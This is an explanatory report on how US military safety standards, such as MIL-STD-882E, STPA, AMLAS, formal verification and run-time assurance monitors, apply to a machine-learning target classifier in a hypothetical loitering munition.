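Code also needs a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise it. For index 1, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) gives modified condition/decision coverage or an equivalent as an example. A decision is a point where the program chooses what to do, and a condition is one of the true-or-false facts on which the choice depends. The tests must make every condition and every decision come out both ways, and must show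 that each condition can change the decision by itself.

Suppose the munition may attack only if it is inside the boundary, has search time left and has received no abort command. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Inside boundary? | Time left? | No abort command? | Attack allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

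Tests 2, 3 and 4 each differ from test 1 in a single condition, and each reverses the decision. Suppose a programmer mistakenly allows an attack whenever no abort command has arrived, regardless of the boundary and the timer. A tester who tried only "all yes" and "all no" would see the correct decision both times and miss the mistake. Test 2 exposes it, because the faulty program attacks from outside the boundary.

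Three conditions have eight possible combinations, so the reduction in tests is small here. Twenty conditions joined in the same way have more than a million, and 21 tests are enough. Passing them all shows that the decision follows its requirement in the cases tested. The tests can't detect an error in the operator's map or something missing from the requirement.

### Rating the munition's functions

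The arming logic is the software that tells the safe-and-arm device when to release one of its locks. If the warhead armed beside the launch crew, it could kill them, so the severity is catastrophic. A separate mechanical lock must also release before the warhead can arm, so the software can't arm it alone. If the design includes enough independent safeguards, the arming logic belongs in category 3 and has an index of 2. A strict reviewer might decide that one mechanical lock isn't "several" safeguards and choose category 2, which would give the software a stricter index of 1.

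A failure of the geofence could also kill people. If the geofence wrongly reports that the munition is inside the boundary, the operator may still have time to send an abort command. A reviewer who trusts the radio link would choose category 2, and one who expects jamming would choose category 1. Either choice requires the same work, because both categories give an index of 1 when the severity is catastrophic.

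The target classifier triggers an attack without the operator's approval, and neither the geofence nor the timer would protect a bus in the search area. A strike on the bus could kill people, so the severity is catastrophic if the board counts the strike as a mishap. Whether the classifier falls in category 1 or 2 again depends on the abort link, but the index is 1 either way.

If a conventional program that compares a vehicle's outline and engine heat with a table of measurements replaced the network, the category, severity and index would stay the same. The program could make the same mistake with the same consequences, and the operator would have the same chance to intervene. The control categories depend on what software can do and what can stop it, not on how it was made. The standard's definition of software covers both instructions and data, so the rules apply to a network even though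 its behaviour comes from stored numbers rather than written instructions.

The rating is therefore sound, but it requires tasks that may be impossible. Nagy and Sivapragasam illustrate the problem with a fictional system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one person and an image-recognition network guides the final approach. They treat delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap. They think developers probably couldn't complete all the required tasks for a learned function whose failure could be catastrophic, because existing code analysis methods don't work on a trained network. If they are right, the munition's programme would have to record a High risk for the classifier however well it scored in trials.

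Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend reducing the software's control over the hazard until better methods exist. For a catastrophic hazard, the best realistic result is category 3 and an index of 2, at which the standard no longer requires code analysis. The munition might reach that level with independent checks on the classifier and a requirement that the operator approve each target. These safeguards could make the munition much safer, but the network would be just as hard to examine as before.

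### The dispute over process evidence

Under the standard, confidence in a program can come from how people built and examined it, without a measured failure rate. A board trusts the geofence because engineers traced its requirements, read its code, tested it with faults and kept records that outsiders can inspect. According to the standard, completing the tasks increases confidence that the software will perform as specified and reduces the number of things in it that could contribute to a hazard. For conventional software, this gives a safety board evidence that is separate from the hit rate.

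The main criticism is that nobody has demonstrated a way to convert a level of rigour into a failure rate. This is a problem when an analyst has to combine software and hardware failures in one estimate. Suppose the munition could attack outside its boundary because its satellite receiver fails, with probability A, or because the geofence code is wrong, with probability B. If the two are independent, the total probability is A + B − AB. The receiver's manufacturer can supply A, but completing all 54 activities for the geofence doesn't produce a figure for B, so the analyst has to treat the code as perfect, guess a number or leave the total unfinished.

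The same gap makes it hard to say how much rigour is enough. The five additional activities at index 1 presumably make software safer than it would be at index 2, but the standard gives no estimate of how much. It also uses High, Serious, Medium and Low both for hardware risks based on probability and for unfinished software work. A Serious risk from a battery and a Serious risk from missing analysis look comparable in a programme's records, although nothing shows that they are equally dangerous.

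Defenders of process evidence reply that a credible failure rate usually isn't available either, because demonstrating a very low one takes an impractical number of trials. Tracing and code analysis, meanwhile, find particular errors that engineers can fix. A failure rate could also miss the most important problem, because reliable software is not necessarily safe. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a presentation to a defence industry conference, lists this among the lessons from the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. For example, a geofence that always enforces its boundary has a failure rate of zero, but if the boundary is badly drawn, the munition may still attack a village.

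The reply is convincing for the geofence, which is a short program that has a clear requirement and that an engineer can check line by line. It gives good reason to believe that rigour reduces risk, but it doesn't show how much risk remains, so the criticism still applies whenever a board needs a numerical estimate of that risk.

Testers can count the classifier's errors, but reading its code explains very few of them. A board might therefore want to rate it as engineers rate a battery, by severity and probability. The hardware matrix would rate the risk High if the munition struck a civilian vehicle on one flight in 200, and Serious only if the rate fell below one in 1,000. The standard leaves some room for this approach, since it says only that software assessment can't rely "solely" on severity and probability. But the strike rate would come from performance trials, so the board would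 lose the separate evidence that level of rigour provides for ordinary code.

### The revision of the standard

The Pentagon has known about the gap on machine learning for years. According to Green, the Air Force's materiel command drafted a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Its cover letter said that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, and called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". A neural network is also deterministic, though, if its weights are frozen after training. The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its planned separate criticality matrix and index for AI were unfinished.

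The draft did not become the next edition. In February 2021 the Pentagon's standardisation officials decided to set up a joint working group to consider whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace it with an industry standard. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group identified 31 possible replacements and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that one in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and its wording would not bind contractors.

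In May 2023, a technical team began listing gaps in the military standard and expected the work to take two or three months. In September 2023, the Department of Defense published Change 1, the amendment on civilian harm. Hales lists no changes to the software control categories or the criticality matrix.

By October 2024 the technical team had identified and prioritized 62 gaps, according to *MIL-STD-882E*, a progress report on the revision (DeLuca and Vega, 2024). If the working group recommended keeping the standard and senior officials agreed, the Air Force would prepare edition F in increments and then decide what to put in an edition G. The report doesn't list the gaps or specify how many concern AI, although the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office takes part in the group's specialist work.

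The best public indication of what edition F may say about AI is Green's list of possible updates as of August 2023, which reflected his own views. The list included level-of-rigour tasks for AI, an expanded functional hazard analysis, a plan for managing safety data and a handbook on machine learning. Green also described proposals for new analyses of the data, such as a study of how errors in a training set could lead to a hazard. These would give a board something to examine besides code and test scores, but none of them was agreed text.

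There is no sign of a published edition F as of October 2026. A commercial standards catalogue still listed the Department of Defense's Change 1 as current in mid-2026.

A programme that needs guidance sooner can write AI tasks into its own contract. Green describes 14 such tasks that Bruce Nagy, a Navy research engineer, prepared in 2022 for the office that runs the Navy's safety board. They cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing, and each includes questions for developers about the safety and reliability of the AI function. The standard lets a programme tailor the software tables with formal approval, but its appendix advises that the result should meet or exceed the usual tasks. Adopting Nagy's list alone would therefore not excuse the munition's developers from analysing the classifier's code.

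## What can be checked in a learned component besides its test scores

The loitering munition's classifier has a software criticality index of 1, which requires the fullest set of rigour tasks. Engineers can carry out part of each task on a learned component. A board worried about the bus needs to know about the network itself, but most of what the engineers find will concern the ordinary software around it.

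### The standard tasks applied to a classifier

Engineers can trace requirements to the classifier but not within it, because each of its answers depends on thousands or millions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in combination. In its 2021 guide on unmanned systems, the Department of Defense acknowledges that when a machine learns a task from experience, there may be no software specification to verify. The closest substitute is the set of labelled training pictures, which gives the right answer only for the pictures it contains.

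Architecture analysis works better because reviewers can do it without understanding how the network works internally. They can still check what happens if the camera fails, which other programs share the processor and what acts on the classifier's output. Design analysis is less informative because a network's design consists mostly of the number, size and type of its layers, and the same design could perform an unrelated task if trained on different images.

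The code that runs a network is usually short and repetitive. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, typically replaces negative totals with zero and passes the numbers on to the next layer. Reviewing it is worthwhile because a reviewer might notice, for instance, that the camera sends its colours in a different order from the training pictures, which could ruin the classifier's accuracy. But the code contains no rules for recognising particular objects, such as buses.

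The usual method fails most clearly on code coverage. One picture executes every line of the loop. Replacing negative totals with zero is a decision with a single condition, so modified condition/decision coverage requires only one negative total and one positive total, and a single picture will almost certainly produce both. If an engineer replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the classifier would be useless but coverage would still be complete. Treating each unit in the network as a separate decision doesn't help much, because a thousand units have 2^1000 combinations of on and off, and no requirement specifies which of them are correct.

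Nagy and Sivapragasam note that trying every input is possible in theory for some designs, but that the computing time rules it out for almost any system. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 versions, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

Some safety-specific tests still work on a learned component. Testers can give the classifier a blank frame, a frozen frame or a damaged weights file and check that no attack follows. A bus seen through a dirty lens should also produce no attack, but that image has endless variations, so testers can only try a sample and count the errors, which is a performance test.

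The Department of Defense's 2021 guide describes the rigour tasks, combined with testing, as sufficient for the time being but likely to become insufficient as autonomous software grows more complex. It says any shortfall could make it impossible to certify the software and then the whole system. MIL-STD-882E is less strict, because it lets a senior official accept the risk of unfinished work. A programme manager who can't complete the tasks therefore has a reason to seek that acceptance instead of certification.

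### The Navy's study of invented robots

The Navy's ordnance safety office funded a study of this problem, which Nagy and Sivapragasam reported in 2021. They began with a table of the people affected, including a safety board member who knows that an AI function matters for safety but has no set of rigour tasks for it, and a warfighter who assumes that the system is safe. The table also lists the safety office's questions, such as what it means to analyse a neural network's design or code when even its developer has a limited understanding of how it works.

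The researchers didn't study a real weapon, possibly because no suitable one was available for open study. Instead, they invented a package-delivery system based on real naval research. Two identical robots travel part of the way on pickup trucks and then walk along satellite-navigation waypoints chosen by an AI mission planner. At a set distance from the recipient, a switch transfers navigation to an image-recognition network, which looks for the recipient's side profile in colour and infrared pictures. Other people in the streets have similar profiles, and some of them may try to steal the packages. The robots must arrive together because the recipient won't wait for the second package, and a late robot might give its package to somebody else.

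The system clearly resembles a pair of missiles, and the paper calls the network a "seeker", the usual name for the part of a missile that finds the target.

A two-point test identifies which functions need special treatment. A function gets one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data in place of an equation that accurately describes the physics. It gets another if they built it from a sample of a larger population. A score of 1 or 2 makes it an "AI type" function. A munition's image classifier would score 1 if all its training pictures were photographs and 2 if some were computer-generated.

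The test is broader than its name suggests, because a straight line fitted to a few dozen measurements would also qualify. That seems sensible for a safety board, since the test covers where a function's behaviour came from, which the software control category leaves out. The board also avoids a long argument about whether a given program is really AI.

The study makes six recommendations. The first three belong to the functional hazard analysis, in which engineers identify the functions that matter for safety. The other three belong to the subsystem hazard analysis, in which they examine in detail how each of those functions could go wrong.

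| | What engineers should do | What it would mean for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score each safety-significant function, name its algorithm and check that a deep network has enough training data | The classifier is an AI type function, and its developers must defend the size of the picture collection |
| 2 | Ask whether conventional code could do the job, perhaps after dividing the inputs into smaller groups | Could a table of vehicle outlines and engine heat replace the network? |
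| 3 | Justify the function's autonomy, and document its weaknesses if nothing else can check it | Why can't the operator approve each target? |
| 4 | Record the hazards in a table like the one for conventional subsystems | An attack on a bus gets its own entry |
| 5 | Ask whether corrupted inputs call for more training data | The training set may need pictures with missing lines or a dirty lens |
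| 6 | Ask how the training data was gathered and whether it matches the inputs in use | Photographs taken from the roadside may not suit a camera looking down |

Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gaps in using functional hazard analysis to identify safety-significant functions. The ratings don't depend on how the software was made, so engineers can establish, without inspecting or running the classifier, that it could kill a bus full of people. This part of the safety finding is separate from performance, but it is harder to show that the hazard is under control.

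For example, the third recommendation is that developers document the expected success rate of any learned function that has no human or conventional check on it, and explain whether an outside body will validate that rate. Outside validation gives the board a separate authority, but the evidence is still a performance score.

The study was more a proposal than an experiment. The researchers had finished analysing the designs of the AI functions, but they were still building the system. They didn't compare engineers who used the recommendations with engineers who didn't, or measure whether the questions helped engineers find hazards that ordinary analysis would miss.

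Their worked example was also an easy one. It was a Naïve Bayes program inside the mission planner, not the image-recognition network, and it used 17 attributes to choose among five classes. For each class, Naïve Bayes multiplies together the probabilities of the individual attributes. If each attribute had only two values, 85 probabilities and the frequencies of the five classes would describe the entire program, and an engineer could read them on one page. The researchers chose it to keep attention on the recommendations rather than the algorithm. A method that works on a program this small may not work on a network with millions of weights.

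### What followed the study

*Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021), a separate review that a Naval Postgraduate School team finished for the Navy in December 2021, concluded that the state of the art in assessing the safety of systems with AI components was "not sufficient for Navy needs". The open questions included how to validate that training data covers the real events that could affect safety, and how to detect faults in the goal that the training process optimises.

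The ordnance safety office's project led to the 14 AI rigour tasks that Green describes. In *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, Nagy (2022) drew on nine of these tasks, according to his slides, to create an AI development plan that a programme could require under its contract. Its five documents justify the use of AI, record good practice in handling data, set out measurements, establish readiness for testing and list classes with missing or sparse data. Nagy also wrote that there was still no "official" guidance on how developers should judge the quality and quantity of training data, and called this the Achilles heel of anyone buying an AI system.

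Training for safety engineers came later. *Defense Acquisition University Courses on Artificial Intelligence and System Safety Engineering* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes an introductory online course with lessons on a criticality index for AI functions and on recognising evidence that AI rigour tasks are complete. An advanced course would teach engineers to write the AI part of a safety data package, but in October 2024 its first four modules were still under development and review. The introductory course therefore covered a criticality index for AI while the military standard still had no separate one.

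### Adding human control

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, worked out how a programme might follow Nagy and Sivapragasam's advice to reduce the software's authority. They point out that 90 percent accuracy is impressive for recommending shoes but alarming for telling a missile launcher from a church steeple. There is also a lot to check, since 31 possible root causes of AI failure across at least 15 weapon functions make at least 465 combinations.

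Analysts can list a mission's tasks in a table and colour each cell to show whether the machine or the person can do the task reliably, less reliably, only partly or not at all. They then look for places where a person could observe what the machine is doing, predict its next step and direct it to do something else. In an example with a delivery robot, the operator can use a screen to confirm the recipient by eye, cancel a delivery, take over the steering, raise the required likelihood of success or switch from the learned recogniser to a conventional one.

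Nagy and Miller argue that involving a person removes the need for a code check and so solves the problem of evaluating the function. Their reading of the standard is correct, but it is optimistic about how well people supervise machines. Berzins reports that operators' poor awareness of the situation when the autopilot handed back control was a major cause of autopilot accidents in aircraft and cars. Supervisors also lose their skills because they rarely practise flying or driving by hand. An operator who has watched the munition correctly identify forty armoured vehicles may check the next identification less carefully.

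If the operator must approve each target, the board can ask for evidence of how many seconds the video is on screen, how clear the picture is and how often trained people reject a bus that the classifier has flagged. This evidence does not depend on the classifier's hit rate, but it requires separate trials with their own error rate. The programme therefore replaces part of the problem of measuring the classifier with the problem of measuring the operator. This may be worthwhile, since people and networks often fail on different pictures.

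### Reviewing data and training

Engineers can inspect the material used to train a network even when they can't inspect the rule it follows. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, compare an AI system with a person who needs the right training to do a critical job, and write that expectations for both must be expressed as a likelihood of success. The comparison gives a reason to review the training, though training can't guarantee success.

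The first thing to review is coverage. Suppose the munition's developers sort 50,000 training pictures by six types of vehicle, four seasons, three times of day and five kinds of background. That makes 360 combinations with an average of 139 pictures each, but a combination such as buses in winter at dusk in a village could still have none. A reviewer can find that gap with a spreadsheet. Nagy and Sivapragasam suggest that developers provide this kind of count by stating how many configurations exist and how many they used in training.

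A spreadsheet with every cell filled doesn't prove good coverage, because the people who chose its categories may have missed some. If nobody listed green school buses, their absence from the data won't show up as an empty cell. Synthetic images can also fill a cell without representing its category well. Nagy identifies unrealistic background noise in synthetic data as a main cause of poor performance in service. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide lists differences between training data and mission data as a performance concern. These differences should concern the safety board just as much, because they could cause a weapon to miss a tank or hit a bus.

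Labels need their own review. Nagy and Miller describe a navigation landmark labelled as 1,500 feet high when its true height is 1,500 metres, an error that could send a weapon into a hillside. Label errors are particularly dangerous when they occur in both the training set and the test set. If labellers marked burnt-out buses as armoured vehicles in both sets of the munition's pictures, a network that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct. Testing against those labels would not reveal the error, but a second team relabelling a sample of the pictures probably would.

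Reviewers should also check that the test pictures aren't near-duplicates of the training pictures. Ten frames taken a second apart from the same aircraft look nearly identical. If seven go into the training set and three into the test set, the score partly measures how well the network memorized that scene. Reviewers can search for near-duplicates without running the classifier, but the main use of the search is to establish whether the classifier's score is believable.

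Reviewers can inspect some training choices directly. The loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise, is often short enough to read. If it gives a missed tank and a wrongly flagged bus the same penalty, it conflicts with a safety requirement that treats flagging the bus as far worse. A reviewer can object to this before anyone has trained a network. Reviewers can also inspect pruning, in which developers delete parts of a network to make it fit on a small processor. The parts that rarely contribute may be the ones needed to recognise a bus covered in snow, even though they look dispensable.

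Any of these reviews can give a board grounds to refuse approval whatever the test score, since an empty cell, a bad label or a misguided formula is a defect in itself. The reviews are not enough to justify approval, because a network trained on clean, varied and correctly labelled pictures can still make mistakes at an unknown rate. Testing is still needed to measure that rate, though a good review makes the measurement more believable.

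### The Army aviation command's approach

The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has tried to change the hazard analysis as well as the list of tasks. Mutuel, in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a 2024 presentation, says that the objectives of certification haven't changed but that the current requirements probably don't suit AI. She lists seven concerns across the life of an AI system:

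- defining safety data and identifying its hazards
- setting training requirements that cover safety
- limiting how developers prune a model
- keeping the training and testing models independent
- making the validation model comprehensive
- implementing the operating conditions for which the system is intended
- feeding information from use back into risk management

The office expects to review systems up to the level at which a person can override the AI's decisions, but not systems at the next level, where nobody can. A person can override the loitering munition only while its radio works, so it moves to the next level if the radio fails.

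Mutuel proposes using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with Leveson. Unlike fault trees, which are used to find parts that might fail, STPA is used to find commands that would be dangerous in a given situation even if every part worked as designed. In its four steps, analysts list the losses that people want to avoid, draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, identify unsafe commands, and work out how each could come about.

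A command can be unsafe in four ways. Applied to the munition's command to attack, they look like this:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The munition circles over an armoured vehicle that is firing on friendly troops |
| Given when dangerous | The munition dives on a bus |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The munition attacks a tank after it has stopped beside a school |
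| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The munition keeps diving after the operator has called off the attack |

In the third row, the classifier has correctly recognised a tank, so the event would count as a success in its test record. Analysts looking only for classification errors might never list it. STPA leads to a new requirement, perhaps that the munition must check the surroundings again just before it dives, and to a test case for that requirement.

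The first row treats a failure to attack as a hazard, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep safety separate from performance. Whether that row belongs in the table depends on the losses the analysts chose at the start. Mutuel's example list of stakeholders includes troops on the ground and noncombatants, who could want opposite settings for the classifier.

The Army office applied the approach to "launched effects", small uncrewed systems that aircraft release in flight, as part of its work on future vertical-lift aircraft. According to Mutuel, the analysis identified missing interfaces and generated test cases that covered several disciplines. She doesn't report how many hazards a conventional analysis would have found, so it's unclear whether this one found more. The office has also begun revising its software safety regulation to adapt every step for AI, from severity criteria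 to the assessment of defects. Mutuel considers this kind of analysis a way forward but not a complete solution.

STPA gives the safety board a list of dangerous situations and a set of requirements derived from possible harm rather than from the mission, so the board has its own pass criterion, independent of the hit rate. If one requirement is that the classifier must not report a bus as an armoured vehicle, STPA doesn't provide evidence that the classifier meets it, because the method doesn't estimate how often that error will occur.

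### Safety arguments for learned components

A safety case can bring this material together. In 2021, the University of York published a method for building one, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the learned component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce evidence and part of the written argument, which they combine into one safety case.

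For the loitering munition, the top claim might be that the classifier is acceptably safe when it searches open farmland in summer daylight. One supporting claim would be that the safety requirement, such as flagging no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, is right. Another would be that the training pictures represent summer farmland, supported by the coverage count and the label audit. The developers would then have to argue, mainly from the finished network's score on a separate set of pictures, that it meets the requirement.

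This layout makes it easy to see how the argument depends on performance. If a reviewer crosses out the test score, the requirement and the data claims remain, but the claim that the network meets its requirement has almost no support.

Navy researchers have considered combining AMLAS with rigour tasks. Lange, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*, suggest that a commander would use the argument to judge whether a use is sound, and the level of rigour to judge how much confidence to place in the argument. A commander could ask whether the present environment lies within the range of the training data and, if it doesn't, whether another argument allows for the difference. The researchers also ask whether weak rigour would undermine the argument, which it surely would if the label audit covered only a few pictures. Their presentation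 is a set of proposals and doesn't report a trial with commanders.

The main objection to safety cases is that people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to succeed. For example, the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. The official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. They had missed the fire hazard, which the safety case was meant to identify.

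A weak safety case is especially hard to spot when it concerns a neural network, because few reviewers can tell a strong claim about training data from one that is only stated confidently. Review boards could reduce this risk by paying a separate team to look for flaws in the argument. A safety case only organises existing evidence, but it is still worth having because developers must explain why a test score from one place should apply in another.

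### Proofs and deliberate searches for failure

Formal verification comes closest to replacing test scores. It proves mathematically that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a defined range, including inputs nobody has tested.

A tiny network shows how it works. Let *a* be a vehicle's heat and *b* its length, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The network has two units and adds them to get a score:

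score = max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *a* + *b* − 0.5)

The munition attacks if the score reaches 1. A bus has *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, so its score is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the munition does not attack it. The engineers want to prove that the munition still would not attack the bus if either measurement were off by up to 0.1.

A quick method calculates each unit's range separately. The first can't exceed 0.4 and the second can't exceed 0.7, so the score can't exceed 1.1, which is above the limit, and the proof fails. But the first unit is highest when *b* is small and the second is highest when *b* is large, so they can't both reach their maximum. A more exact method uses the fact that neither unit's total goes below zero anywhere in the range. The score is therefore (*a* − *b*) + (*a* + *b* − 0.5), or 2*a* − 0.5, which is at most 0.9, so the bus is safe throughout the range.

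The exact method requires a lot of computation because each unit can be on or off, and in the worst case the verifier has to consider every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each added unit. In 2017, researchers at Stanford verified properties of experimental drone collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, which have about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Their program, Reluplex, ruled out most of these without examining them individually. Newer tools are faster and can handle much larger networks when the range of inputs is small enough, but the difficulty can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

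For the munition, writing the safety rule may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. The collision-avoidance networks had five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed, so engineers could write a safety rule directly in terms of them. A camera supplies thousands of pixels, and nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a bus. Engineers have to check a weaker property instead, for instance that no slight change in pixel brightness will make the network classify one particular picture of a bus as an armoured vehicle.

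Such a proof covers an enormous number of pictures and does not depend on the hit rate. It is the strongest independent evidence available about the network itself, but the pictures it covers all look alike. A picture of the same bus from another angle, or with snow on its roof, has pixel values far outside the range.

The developers could repeat the proof for many pictures, but the evidence would then become less independent of performance testing. If they prove the property for 950 out of 1,000 bus pictures, the board has a figure of 95 percent that depends on who chose the pictures. This measurement is more demanding than an ordinary test score, but it has the same weakness if the pictures don't resemble what the weapon would encounter in war.

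A Department of Defense guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems (2025) recommends formal methods, which include mathematical proofs, as a supplement to testing. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a university research centre that works for the Pentagon, puts more emphasis on looking for ways the system can fail. It recommends moving beyond fixed performance measures to stress testing and "optimization-based falsification", a computer search for conditions that violate a safety assumption.

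A search program could test the classifier by starting with a simulated bus and varying the viewing angle, light, snow and mud. After each change, it would keep the version that brought the classifier's score closer to triggering an attack. An ordinary test measures how often the classifier fails on typical pictures, whereas the search looks for the worst failure it can find. One convincing failure is enough to challenge a claim that the classifier rejects buses under those conditions, even if its average score is excellent.

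An enemy can also search for inputs that make a network fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network give the wrong answer, for example by painting a pattern on a roof. Berzins found in 2021 that no published defence against them was viable, and that a single software toolbox contained 50 ways to create them. Nagy wrote the following year that adversarial attacks aren't considered a system safety issue, although they do affect confidence in the model. That division makes sense in an office where other specialists handle hostile action, but it makes less sense for potential victims, since an enemy could use an adversarial example to make a munition attack a bus full of people.

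A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The classifier may be robust, the search may have missed the inputs that cause failures, or the simulated snow may not resemble real snow. The board also can't turn the result into a failure rate, because the program selects pictures that are difficult rather than common. If the munition's developers report that a week of searching produced no failures, the board should ask to see the search's settings, and it will still need an estimate of how often the classifier goes wrong in ordinary use.

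## Deterministic limits and monitors around a learned component

Engineers who can't show that a classifier is reliable can still limit what it can do. In this design the learned component only proposes an action, and separate conventional software or hardware permits the action, blocks it or substitutes a safer one. The loitering munition already has two such limits, the geofence and the timer. A safety board can examine both with ordinary software methods, and its finding about them doesn't depend on how accurate the classifier is. This design separates the board's evidence from the performance trials more than any other, but it works only for hazards that a simple program can recognise.

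### Deterministic checkpoints

In its 2021 guide on unmanned systems, the Department of Defense introduced the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point at which an operator or a program reviews what the autonomous software plans to do. The checkpoint gives the autonomous function a task, compares the resulting plan with set limits and authorises it if it stays within them. If the operator has kept the final decision, the checkpoint sends them the plan and the result of the comparison for a "go/no-go" answer. The word "deterministic" suits a short program that engineers can verify, but it is odd for a human reviewer, who may judge the same picture differently on two occasions.

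The guide recommends limits on how long a function may run, where it may run and how far it may control the vehicle's movement. On the munition, the timer limits how long the function runs and the geofence limits where. A limit on movement might forbid steep dives until the arming sequence is complete. Automatic checkpoints matter most where AI performs a safety-significant function and no operator can supervise it.

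Deterministic limits let a board describe the worst case without knowing anything about the classifier. If the munition carries one warhead and may search four square kilometres for 20 minutes, the worst result is one attack on anything in that area during that time. Planners can then ask who is likely to be there, but the limits do not protect a bus inside the area.

The guide also calls for physical and functional partitioning of safety-significant software. On the munition, the geofence would have its own processor, memory and power supply, and the guidance program's commands would reach the control surfaces only through a switch that the geofence operates. If a second cable bypassed the switch, the classifier could steer the munition out of the area even if the geofence worked correctly. Reviewers can check the wiring diagrams for such a cable without running the classifier.

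### Run-time assurance

The guide's example of an automatic checkpoint comes from the first edition of F3269, a civil standard published by the standards organisation ASTM International as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). ASTM replaced it with *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which it still listed as active in March 2026. The standard's method, run-time assurance, relies on checks during flight where engineers can't complete the usual checks during design. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the revision and traces the idea to 1998 work on the "simplex architecture", in which a simple, dependable controller protects a system from a more capable but less dependable one.

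| Part | What it does | On the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the main job but has not passed the usual assurance process | The classifier and the guidance program that follows its reports |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only what the other parts can trust | A program that compares the satellite position with the motion sensors |
| Safety monitor | Compares behaviour with the limits and decides what should be in control | The geofence program |
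| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source at a time | The circuit between the guidance program and the control surfaces |
| Recovery function | Takes over and keeps the system within its limits | A programmed turn back into the search area |

Every part except the complex function needs full assurance. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if the complex function would have needed the highest level of assurance, the parts that restrain it need that level. The munition's programme would therefore still have to complete the most demanding set of rigour tasks, but on short pieces of code that engineers can read and trace.

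Under the 2021 edition of ASTM's run-time assurance standard, designers can upgrade the complex function after certification with only small changes to the approval. For example, a munition's developers could retrain its classifier without reopening the case for the geofence, but they would still have to reconsider any hazard that the geofence doesn't control. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. The standard covers civil aircraft, so a weapons board would have to adapt it.

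### One cycle at the boundary

The standard distinguishes the limit that the system must never cross from a trigger threshold set inside that limit. Crossing the threshold starts the recovery function, and if the system still crosses the limit, run-time assurance has failed. The gap between the two must allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

Suppose the munition flies at 30 metres per second. It covers 15 metres in the half second it needs to detect a problem and switch control. A turn at a 30-degree bank carries it about 160 metres further towards the boundary, and its estimated position may be wrong by 10 metres. These add up to 185 metres, so the engineers set the threshold 200 metres inside the boundary.

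Now the classifier reports an armoured vehicle just outside the search area:

1. The input manager receives a new position five times a second. Consecutive positions should be about 6 metres apart, so it would reject a jump of 500 metres.
2. The guidance program asks to fly towards the vehicle.
3. The monitor calculates that the munition is 198 metres from the boundary and approaching it, which is past the threshold.
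4. The switch disconnects the guidance program and connects the recovery function.
5. The recovery function turns the munition back, at worst about 13 metres before the boundary.

If the monitor returned control as soon as the munition was 200 metres inside the boundary again, the guidance program would steer it towards the same vehicle and the cycle would repeat. The standard calls this rapid switching "chattering" and advises designers to prevent it. The monitor could keep control until the munition was 300 metres inside and then exclude that vehicle as a target. If a strong wind pushed the munition over the boundary anyway, the munition would need a last resort, such as disarming itself and coming down.

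The cycle does not stop a munition inside the boundary from diving on a vehicle outside it, so the monitor also needs the target's position. It could estimate this from the munition's height and the camera's angle. At a height of 300 metres, with the vehicle 600 metres ahead, a one-degree error in that angle misplaces the vehicle by about 27 metres. The target check therefore needs its own margin. It also depends on the same camera as the classifier.

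### Multiplying the probabilities

The chance of an unsafe act is:

P(unsafe act) = P(unsafe proposal) × P(monitor fails, given an unsafe proposal)

If the guidance program commands an attack outside the boundary on one flight in 100, and the monitor misses one such command in 10,000, an attack outside the boundary happens on one flight in a million.

The figure of one in 100 comes from trials of the classifier. A board that does not want to rely on those trials can leave the classifier out of the analysis, as it does for the fuze, and assume an unsafe attempt on every flight. The result is then one attack outside the boundary in 10,000 flights, which is a hundred times worse but depends only on evidence about the monitor.

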